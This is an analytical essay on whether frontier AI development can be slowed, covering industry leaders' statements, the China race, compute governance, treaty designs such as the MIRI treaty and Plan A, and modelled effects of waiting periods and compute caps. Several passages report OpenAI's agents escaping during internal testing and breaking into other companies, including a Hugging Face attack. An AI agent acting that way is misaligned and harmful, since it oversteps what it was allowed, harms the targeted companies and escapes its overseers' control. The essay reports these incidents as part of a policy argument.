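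Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected the reason for slowing down. He told CBS that there was no chance of AI ending the world by 2030, according to Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. Weeks earlier he had said that AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since a company can lose control of its software without the world ending, but the emphasis changed a lot. He also suggested that the people issuing the warnings "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", as Hong (2026) reported. Later he pressed Amodei about his warnings at the White House, according to Stan (2026), in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*.

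If Huang is right about the risk, the lone racer keeps its payoff of 4 and the case for holding back mostly disappears. But saying the risk is zero is a much stronger claim than saying it is low, and the July incident shows that developers can lose control of their agents, at least on a small scale. His forecast also stops at 2030, so it doesn't rule out later dangers. Huang has an interest in the race continuing, because Nvidia sells chips to most of the racers and profits whoever wins.

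Huang also told Trump that the president "saw through" the warnings, which Trump had called a hoax, as PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump the president 'saw through' AI doomsaying* reported. Trump's view mattered because the second and third steps of Amodei's plan depend on the American government. ABC News listed his opposition as an obstacle to a coordinated slowdown, along with competition and the profit motive.

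### Whose interests does pacing serve?

Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei means what he says but doesn't trust the plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he argues that all the proposals benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race at the time, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power at Anthropic.

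Karpf's best point is that banks put up with supervisors in their offices because the government requires it. He doubts that putting evaluators inside AI companies would work without such a requirement. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who sat beside its staff, did similar work and earned a fifth as much would soon apply for jobs there, while evaluators on similar pay would depend on the industry's own backers for the money. He compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal. He also quotes another critic's view that METR, the evaluator Amodei names, isn't independent enough and that Anthropic can take back any power METR has.

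METR has publicly criticized Anthropic's risk reporting, which one wouldn't expect from Karpf's theory. But an evaluator can be honest and still have no way to make a company slow down. Karpf concludes that governments should do the regulating, which doesn't support the claim that a slowdown is impossible. He writes that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable.

The financial motives are mixed. Roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on optimism about AI, according to Axios, and a third of the country's wealth is in the same shares, so a slowdown that investors took seriously could be very expensive for the people calling for it. The same weekend, Altman announced that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, saying it had too much safety work to do, while Anthropic carried on preparing its own sale. Musk stands to gain from Anthropic's success because the company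 is a major customer for his data centres. Berkowitz suggests that the companies might also be proposing limits to avoid harsher ones, such as the forced pause and ban on the most advanced AI that Senator Bernie Sanders is pushing for.

A leader has more to gain from pacing than its rivals, because a slowdown that affects everyone equally keeps it in front. That is a reason to be suspicious of how Anthropic would write the rules. It is also a practical problem, because a company in third place gets less than 3 from mutual slowing and may refuse unless the rules leave it some way to catch up.

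### What the companies did

OpenAI had already slowed one model on its own, five weeks before Amodei's essay. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), it said it couldn't rule out "critical" abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. According to OpenAI, a model at that level can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety policy required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. The company paused some internal work on Astra and delayed its wider release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

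This may have been the first time that a frontier developer publicly slowed a model because of what it could do in a cyberattack. It doesn't fit the simple prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer never holds back alone. But OpenAI had selfish reasons for the delay. Its agents had just broken into other companies, and releasing a model that was better at hacking without safeguards could have brought lawsuits, angry customers and regulation. When a developer would itself be harmed by an accident, it gains less from racing alone than the simple dilemma assumes.

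The delay was also short. By 1 September OpenAI was preparing to release Astra with limits on access to its most powerful cyber tools, and said that a broadly available version was "coming soon", according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had deactivated another unreleased model, which had played a key role in the Hugging Face attack. So a company can hold back one model for a few weeks, or give one up, while the race continues, but delaying superintelligence would require much more.

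OpenAI showed little sign of restraint in the autumn and was still replacing its models quickly. One of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack was GPT-5.6 Sol. Four months after the attack, on 23 November, OpenAI began releasing a version of a newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol, to ChatGPT's paying users, according to MacRumors (2026).

Release dates are an imperfect test of a slowdown. OpenAI had probably started work on GPT-6.2 before September, and Amodei had explained that pacing didn't mean halting training or technical progress. Nobody outside the companies can tell how fast they would have gone without the calls for restraint. Anthropic has taken some voluntary steps since then, and Amodei has followed his essay with proposals for legislation. Still, there is little sign that the leaders' agreement noticeably slowed frontier development within two months. Competition still seems to drive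 companies that say they want to escape it, roughly as the July letter predicted.

### The China argument

An agreement among American companies would still leave out China, and this is the main argument of most opponents of a slowdown. The UnHerd writer Elliot Leavy made the objection in his title, *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). Amodei accepts much of this objection, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over Chinese projects, because any further slowdown would let those projects pull ahead.

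The United States has far more computing power than China, but the best Chinese models are close behind the American ones. *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese companies own about 5% of the world's AI compute. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's May policy paper on competition with China cites an analysis in which the Chinese chipmaker Huawei reaches only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic attributes the strength of Chinese models partly to smuggled chips and access to data centres abroad, so ownership figures probably understate the computing power that Chinese developers can use.

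Another explanation is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed who now campaigns for AI regulation, says that much of Chinese companies' innovation has come from distillation. Hyams argues that these companies therefore advance mainly at the pace of American ones, and would probably slow down if the Americans did. How far this is true is uncertain, since Hyams does not attribute all of their innovation to distillation.

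How long a leader can delay its progress without being overtaken depends heavily on how much its rivals copy from it. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and cut their pace in half. If Chinese companies keep going at full speed, they catch up after a year, and by then the Americans have delayed their own progress by six months. Now suppose that half of the Chinese pace comes from copying American models. Chinese progress would fall to three quarters of its old speed, so catching up would take two years, and the Americans could delay their progress by a year. If Chinese progress came entirely from copying, the Chinese would never catch up.

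The Substack essay *America First* takes this further and suggests that coordination between American companies might slow the frontier while preserving their lead. One reason it gives is that companies could publish new capabilities more slowly without slowing their internal progress nearly as much. Its author calls this speculation. Slowing releases alone would give rivals less to copy, but it would do little about either of Amodei's two worries, because OpenAI's agents escaped during internal testing and AI that speeds up AI research does so inside the company.

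Limited compute could prolong the lead over China. If compute tightly limits AI progress, China's small share of it would make it hard for Chinese developers to overtake, even with plenty of AI researchers. People who expect an intelligence explosion from software alone therefore have more reason to worry about China than those who expect compute to limit progress.

Bauschard doubts that "a lead in AI" means much without further detail. In *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he points out that one country could have the best model while the other has more robots in its factories or better cyber defences. He thinks Amodei is too quick to infer Chinese military domination from a Chinese lead in AI, since drones also need minerals, factories and trained engineers. A very large lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a warning that China might attack Taiwan or American interests if it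 believed American companies were about to reach human-level AI.

He also sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay, which warns that AI could escape human control but assumes that Chinese AI would obey the Chinese state. This is not quite fair, because Amodei considers both possibilities, writing that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI and could dominate democracies militarily if they kept it. But beating China is worth little if whoever builds the AI first is likely to lose control of it. If control is easy, winning may be worth a great deal, but the main reason for slowing down is gone.

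How China would respond is even less certain. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having the same kind of "we'd-better-stop moment". But according to Hyams, Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, argued that same month that AI threatens the Communist Party's rule and called for more control over the technology. China already has strict rules on deepfakes and on AI products for children, and a Chinese court has ruled that companies can't replace workers with AI.

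These rules show that China is willing to restrain its AI companies when it sees a threat, but not that it would slow its most advanced research. A government that fears what AI might do to its power could decide to build AI under tighter state control. It matters more whether China's leaders think a superintelligence could escape their control too. If they do, China also has less to gain from racing alone, and an agreement to slow down could suit both sides. American policy has not been consistent with an all-out race either, because the Trump administration reopened sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China.

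Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, and compares such a slowdown to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side its deterrent. The comparison works best if both sides slow down together. It is weaker if one can cheat unnoticed, because a hidden AI project might win the whole race, while a hidden missile only adds to a stockpile.

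The United States could therefore slow down somewhat without China's agreement, and more if Chinese progress depends on American models. To slow down further, each government would need good reason to believe that the other was slowing down too. The think tank IFP recommends that the American government use its AI talks with China to prepare ways to check this.

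## Could governments enforce a slowdown?

Countries that agreed to slow down would have to check on each other, and even a government acting alone would have to check on its own companies. Ideas are almost impossible to police, because researchers take them from one employer to the next, and anyone who gets hold of a trained model can copy it. Chips are easier to police, because frontier AI takes tens of thousands of them, in buildings that can use as much electricity as a city. Compute governance regulates AI by tracking, limiting or withholding chips and data centres.

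*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) was the first full statement of the case for governing AI through computing power. It points to four features of AI chips. Large groups of them are hard to hide because they need so much space and power. Sellers can refuse to supply them, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. Inspectors can measure computing power. And only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, or the machines that print them. Governments could therefore use chips to see who is building powerful AI, influence what gets built and when, and enforce rules. The paper lists "changing the overall pace of AI progress" as an option, though its 19 authors disagreed about which options would be wise.

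The supply of AI chips is still concentrated. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), every company that can design AI chips and every factory that can produce them is in the United States, China or a country that depends heavily on one of the two. In 2024, most proposals for government limits focused on the size of a single training run. AI now does much of the research, so a company can also improve its models by running more AI researchers and more experiments. Newer proposals therefore limit research compute as well.

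### The tools

Governments already use export controls, which forbid companies to sell certain goods abroad without permission. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. These controls are meant to slow China, not AI as a whole, and they have slowed it less than people expected. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) thought that developers without the best chips could match the most advanced models two to three years late, as long as better algorithms remained widely available. The best Chinese models are now only months behind. But Chinese companies were never fully cut off from advanced chips, so this doesn't show that chips are unimportant.

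Reporting rules are less drastic. They don't slow anyone down by themselves, but the stronger tools depend on them because a government can't limit data centres it doesn't know about. Sastry and colleagues suggest that cloud providers and developers report large training runs, and that countries keep an international register of AI chips. In 2023 President Biden ordered American companies to report their largest data centres and training runs, but Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The EU still requires developers to notify it when they train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic).

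Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law that would let the American government block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. He wants a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, agrees that the government should have this power but doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgements, because the science of measuring these risks is so undeveloped.

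Limits on research compute leave less to judgement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published a week after the July letter from AI companies' employees, contains the most detailed version. Each frontier company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making its models more capable. If the government raised the customers' share to 100%, the rule would amount to a pause.

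A company could call almost anything safety research, so the AI Futures Project would make companies publish the code and results of that work, with few exceptions. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would then fund the work alone but share the benefits with every competitor. Too much openness could make the research less useful, though, because companies wouldn't want to run safety tests on their best secret methods. The AI Futures Project would therefore start the safety share of compute at about 5% and raise it once the rules worked. Auditors with the same access as employees would check the figures, and the rules would bar companies from getting round the limits by buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' conversations.

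Governments could also make companies wait before using a new model to help build the next one. The AI Futures Project suggests about nine months. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days to begin with, and Anthropic is trying out 14 days. The auditors would have to decide what counts as helping with research, which seems harder than measuring how many chips are used for each task. IFP would make such limits conditional. The government would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are dangerous, and past a set threshold it would give companies incentives to move their compute and staff to other work, such as new applications of the models they already have.

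Inspection between countries is the least developed tool. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing security cameras immediately if governments let them in. It is much harder to find out what the chips are computing without also learning the owner's secrets or reading users' conversations. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) says this could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. They would need to install monitoring devices in data centres and build a data centre that both sides trust to analyse the results in private.

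Some of this work has hardly begun. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* presents a first design for such a system, and its author hopes critics will find the flaws before anyone tests it in a laboratory. Verifying AI in mobile devices such as weapons looks harder, because governments are very unlikely to open them to foreign inspectors. This matters less for a slowdown at the frontier, which mostly concerns data centres, than it would for a treaty on military AI.

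### A treaty to stop

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, combine most of these tools in one design. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would wipe out humanity. Their treaty would work as follows:

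1. The United States and China form a council to run the agreement. They persuade other countries to join by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and put sanctions on some that refuse.
2. Intelligence agencies and police find the existing AI chips, using sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory.
3. Owners move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored data centre. (The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.)
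4. Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither.
5. Inspectors check that the monitored chips are running existing models or doing approved training.
6. Governments ban research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the treaty impossible to verify.
7. If someone breaks the rules or builds superintelligence outside the treaty, members respond with diplomacy and sanctions, and then with whatever else might stop the project.

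People could go on using the AI they already have, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars. That gives countries a reason to join. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII*, a commentary on the draft's rules for checking chip use, compares this to nuclear inspections, which let countries without nuclear weapons keep nuclear materials for peaceful uses.

But the limit on new training is very strict. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the treaty's limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

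The limit of 16 chips makes sense given the limits on training. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. A small hidden group of chips could therefore break the rules, but only slowly.

Better algorithms would soon undermine this. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues use. After three years at that rate, the same 16 chips could train a model in four weeks that would take them two years now. Governments would then have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues think such monitoring would be wrong even if it were possible, and this is their main reason for wanting to ban research. They also worry about sudden leaps. The transformer, the design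 that modern language models use, cut the computing power needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

Scher and colleagues think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and look for unfamiliar methods in the training runs the treaty allows. This argument is weaker now than it was in November 2025, because AI systems do a growing share of the research and a government learns nothing about them by interviewing scientists.

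Recent progress in AI causes a second problem. Scher and colleagues wanted countries to act before anyone had trained an AI that could do much of AI research, because after that a treaty would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have trained such an AI, or come close. A treaty signed today would therefore probably need more intrusive inspections than the draft describes.

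The last step is also the most dangerous. Most small countries would probably give in to joint sanctions from the United States and China. But neither power could safely use force against the other, so each would have to keep its word mainly because it feared the AI race more than it wanted to win it. Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was frightened enough in 2025, and they suggest starting with small steps that build trust.

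### A treaty to keep going slowly

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published its own design for a slowdown, called Plan A, in *AI 2040*. It is written as a story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction, and puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5–20%. Lifland, who works at the project, calls the MIRI treaty Plan S.

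| | MIRI treaty (Plan S) | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| New frontier models | None until researchers can make them safe, perhaps for decades | Allowed below a ceiling that both countries raise together |
| Research on AI | Governments ban the dangerous kinds | Companies publish their methods and algorithms |
| Data centres | Inspectors monitor the existing ones | Both countries also build many new ones, open to each other's auditors |
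| When superintelligence may arrive | After years of proven success in controlling AI | In the story, 2040 |

Plan A also starts with chips. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, track down existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that each side can audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. After an initial pause, companies would train better models until the mid-2030s, then stop at about the level of the best human experts. Those AI systems would work in sealed data centres on making superintelligence safe.

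The main reason not to simply stop, as Astral Codex Ten explains, is that treaties break down. The agreements that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted about three decades, and the 2015 deal with Iran fared much worse. A longer pause also gives cheats more time to become a threat. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than ten years to become a serious one. That estimate looks optimistic if algorithms keep improving as fast as they have. If they became three times as efficient each year, 1.5% of today's chips could do in under four years what all of them can do now, and under Plan A the secret project could read everyone else's algorithms.

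According to passages quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, people should prefer Plan S if they expect the deal to last and doubt that more capable AI would help much with safety. They should prefer Plan A if they expect the deal to collapse and think they can safely use more capable AI to do the safety research. Both judgements are uncertain. The AI Futures Project leans towards Plan A, but expects even a well-run version to be dangerous.

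Plan A includes an unusual precaution in case the agreement collapses. By then both sides would have far more chips than when they signed, and could race faster. So China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival could quickly seize them. Each side would destroy its own chips rather than lose them. Friedman objects, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, that Canada and Mongolia have interests of their own, and that easy targets invite attack. In a crisis, or after a false alarm, each government would have a reason to strike first. Friedman seems right about this, and it counts heavily against building so many new data centres, but much less against the rest of the plan. Friedman accepts that large data centres and chip factories are comparatively easy to observe.

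Amodei considers any pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and developers can build it safely. All three are about whether a pause is desirable, and the first matters only if authoritarian states would refuse to join or cheat. Lifland disagrees on both counts. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they had to.

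### Leaks

All forms of compute governance have gaps, because algorithms improve, people smuggle chips, and companies copy each other's models. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. An unnamed American official called distillation the main reason that China has narrowed the gap, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), but two people who know the Chinese companies said it was one of several reasons.

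Distillation weakens chip controls because copying an ability takes much less computing power than developing it. It weakens a slowdown at the frontier much less, because companies that copy the leaders slow down with them. This is one reason the AI Futures Project thinks the United States could usefully start a slowdown alone.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to control. A government can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own computers, but it can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Users can also strip out the safeguards. Plan A therefore advises against releasing the weights of frontier models, which could help a secret project start an intelligence explosion, though it does make companies publish their algorithms. But someone who downloads a model gets only what its developer has already built. Running millions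 of copies to improve it takes a great many chips, so limits on chips would still slow down most people who tried.

These leaks would shorten a slowdown, but they don't make one impossible. According to Reading 3 of the inevitability thesis, no feasible coalition can change the date at all. For that to be true, smugglers would have to supply enormous numbers of chips, and copiers would have to overtake the companies they copy. The longer a slowdown is meant to last, the better enforcement needs to be. Holding the leading companies back for a year takes much less enforcement than keeping every country from superintelligence for thirty years, when one successful cheat would defeat the purpose.

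### Power over the chips

An agency that could stop dangerous AI would have great power. It would know who owned large amounts of computing power, what they did with it and, under the MIRI treaty, which scientists to watch. Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the main risks of compute governance, along with threats to privacy and leaks of commercial secrets. They recommend exempting small amounts of compute, reviewing the rules regularly, and limiting compute only for dangers serious enough that governments have to act in advance.

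Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the treaty they propose, but think it would be worse if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed orders, because perhaps one to ten people would then control the most powerful technology in history. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants, restrict some nuclear research and watch their own citizens, and that a treaty could come with narrow powers and shared control.

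That reply is persuasive to anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years. Someone who thinks it is far off or impossible would be accepting new surveillance for very little benefit. Existing government surveillance is also a weak justification for more, since many people already object to it.

Governments can reduce the danger of abuse through the design of the rules. As the AI Futures Project points out, a limit on research compute applies to every frontier company in the same way, so a president can't easily use it to punish one. A president could much more easily abuse a power to judge each model's risk. This is a reason to prefer crude rules, even though careful judgement by honest officials would do more for safety.

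### What governments did in 2026

The clearest demonstration of government power over a frontier company came in June 2026, just after Anthropic released Fable 5, a limited version of its more powerful model Mythos 5. On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model, and by that night the company had taken both offline for everyone, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). DW reported that the order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic presumably cut off all users because it couldn't quickly sort them by nationality.

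Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, after nearly three weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that the government had spent the time working with Anthropic to make sure the model fitted American interests. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on rules for future models. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

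The American government was able to take one of the world's most capable models off the market within hours, under export laws it already had. This is strong evidence that governments have power over AI companies. It is weaker evidence that they can slow AI research, because the order restricted who could use two finished models and didn't forbid Anthropic to train the next one. The order did, however, cut Anthropic's foreign researchers off from the company's best tools.

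The episode also shows why people worry about giving governments this power. Anthropic complained that the order didn't specify the security concern, and said the government should block models only through a transparent legal process. S&P Global (2026) reported that other government departments did not review the decision, and that the official in charge of export controls told Congress they didn't have to. Ten days before the order, Trump had set up a voluntary system for checking companies' advanced models for up to a month before release.

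Events in the autumn showed much less will to use this power. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It might make some companies more careful, and it mentions possible future laws, but it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks seemed to think no more was needed.

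The US government has the most power to slow AI, but for now it doesn't want to. In November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). Earlier that month he had said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). His position has changed often and may change again.

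European governments have also retreated from some AI rules. An amendment that took effect in July postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties cover AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and medical devices, so the delay has little direct effect on the race to superintelligence, but it shows how readily governments put off rules they have already passed.

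The most hopeful development came during a Chinese state visit in September, when the White House took steps towards a hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other. Amodei praised the move in his November essay. But a hotline would not slow AI development or let either country inspect the other's data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but didn't allow inspections of each other's missile bases until 1988.

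## How much time would a slowdown buy?

The United States could start slowing AI without a treaty. On 30 November 2026 Amodei outlined a federal law that would include a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to help build later ones. The wait would start at 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could make it much longer. Meanwhile, the company could test the new model, use it for other work and continue its research with older models.

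Companies have used AI in their own research for years, often for dull jobs such as writing code to filter training data. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei describes a spectrum that runs from these jobs to full recursive self-improvement, which he thinks could soon be possible and would be dangerous. A ban on full recursive self-improvement would require regulators to decide when people were no longer involved in the process. A waiting period mostly avoids that question because it lengthens every round of improvement, whether or not people are involved. Amodei calls it a "control rod", after the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction.

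Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make later models more capable. Anthropic has also postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), it moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

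In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) calculates that if Anthropic is six model generations away from losing control of its AI, one 14-day wait per generation would buy only 84 days. He considers even this estimate generous, because it assumes that the company makes no progress while it waits.

### Why the delays are so short

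The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced a computer simulation of AI research at a leading company. In the simulation, researchers and chips improve the AI software, and the improved AI does more of the next round of research. Users can estimate a policy's effect by running the simulation with and without it and comparing the dates at which AI reaches various milestones.

Lifland used the model to estimate the delay to the full automation of AI research and to the automation of nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used it to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

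| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90 days | About 2 months | About 5 months | Not estimated |

(Lifland gives ranges for a wait of 60 to 90 days, and the table assumes that the shorter delay goes with the shorter wait.)

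A waiting period slows a company only a little at first because, as Gould and Bostock explain, its research continues with a model that is only slightly worse. For example, if AI makes research twice as fast today and 2.2 times as fast in two months, a company that has to use two-month-old models will then work at about 91% of the speed it could otherwise reach. If the speed-up were doubling every two months, the same rule would halve the company's speed.

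A fixed delay therefore slows progress more as an explosion speeds up. In the growth model with r at 1.5 and a first doubling of six months, if every improvement reached the AI researchers two months late, the first two doublings together would take about six weeks longer. A thousandfold improvement would take about 42 months instead of 35, and the equation would never reach infinity, because no improvement could speed up research until two months after someone made it.

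This is a good reason for a slowdown to target the feedback loop. The AI Futures Project points out that people who doubt AI will improve itself rapidly can also support a waiting period, because if they are right, the rule will hardly slow anything down.

The six-week delay to pretraining has a much smaller effect. Lifland's median estimate is that it puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic didn't stop its other research during those six weeks, so it can keep improving its existing models, and the training run that starts in January can use methods discovered since November. Pretraining is only one input to progress, and when it is delayed, the others make up most of the lost time.

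All of these estimates are uncertain. Lifland's are medians from wide distributions, and he generously assumes that the 60-to-90-day rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock get similar results, but this is weak confirmation because they used the same model. That model has also been wrong recently, since it had made the speed-up implied by METR's report look very unlikely. Some errors should cancel out when one simulated date is subtracted from another, but an error about the speed of the feedback loop would not, because the effect of a waiting period depends on that speed.

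The estimates also describe only a leading company that follows the rule. If Anthropic waits alone and a rival is three weeks behind, it can delay the first superintelligence by at most about three weeks. So a voluntary wait doesn't do much to refute reading 2 of the inevitability thesis, that no single actor can change the date. A law that covered every American company would be different, at least until Chinese companies caught up.

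### Limiting research compute

A cap on research compute could buy more time. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that allowing companies to spend at most 15% of their compute on improving capabilities, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. In their example, a company without a cap spends 64% of its compute on improving capabilities and 19% on serving customers, so the cap would cut its research compute to less than a quarter of the old level. Progress would probably slow by less, because researchers can partly make up for the lost compute. Larsen and Dean published in a hurry and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

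*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a simpler estimate for a related policy, slowing the growth of compute. It assumes that algorithms improve only as fast as compute for experiments allows. If compute then grows half as fast, the length of task that AI can complete also grows half as fast. For example, if task length had been doubling every four months, a sixteenfold increase would take 32 months instead of 16. But the assumption excludes an explosion driven by software alone, so the estimate can't show how well slowing compute growth would work against one.

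A cap slows progress at once, while a waiting period slows it most after AI has taken over most of the research. According to *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), caps are about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and the best policy would combine the two. The AI Futures Project thinks that time late in the process is worth more, because the danger is greater then and more capable AI is available to help with safety research. That favours the waiting period, but only if governments impose it before the late stage begins.

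A California bill introduced in December, SB 27, includes both a cap and a waiting period. It would take effect in April 2027, though it doesn't yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the wait. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's sponsors, think in *Analyzing SB 27* that it might buy a year or so if they are "quite optimistic". They also found a serious loophole. The rules cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so a company could do its research with a new model just below that threshold. Algorithms improve so fast that this smaller model might well be better than the older, larger ones that the waiting period would allow.

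### Would a pause store up a faster jump?

Some people worry that holding AI back would only make it advance faster later. Chipmakers would keep making chips during a pause, and companies could use them all for training as soon as it ended. Compute that companies could have used for training but didn't is called a compute overhang.

Suppose that the largest training run would normally grow threefold each year. The table shows its size with no pause, and with a two-year pause followed by either of two extreme outcomes:

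| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years, when the pause ends | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Pause, then full catch-up | 1 | 1 | 9 | 27 |
| Pause, then the old growth rate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

With full catch-up, the largest training run becomes nine times bigger at once, and AI is soon where it would have been without the pause. Safety researchers get two extra years with the old models, but no time to study the ones that would have come in between. If growth instead resumes at the old rate, the delay lasts and the largest run doesn't suddenly jump in size.

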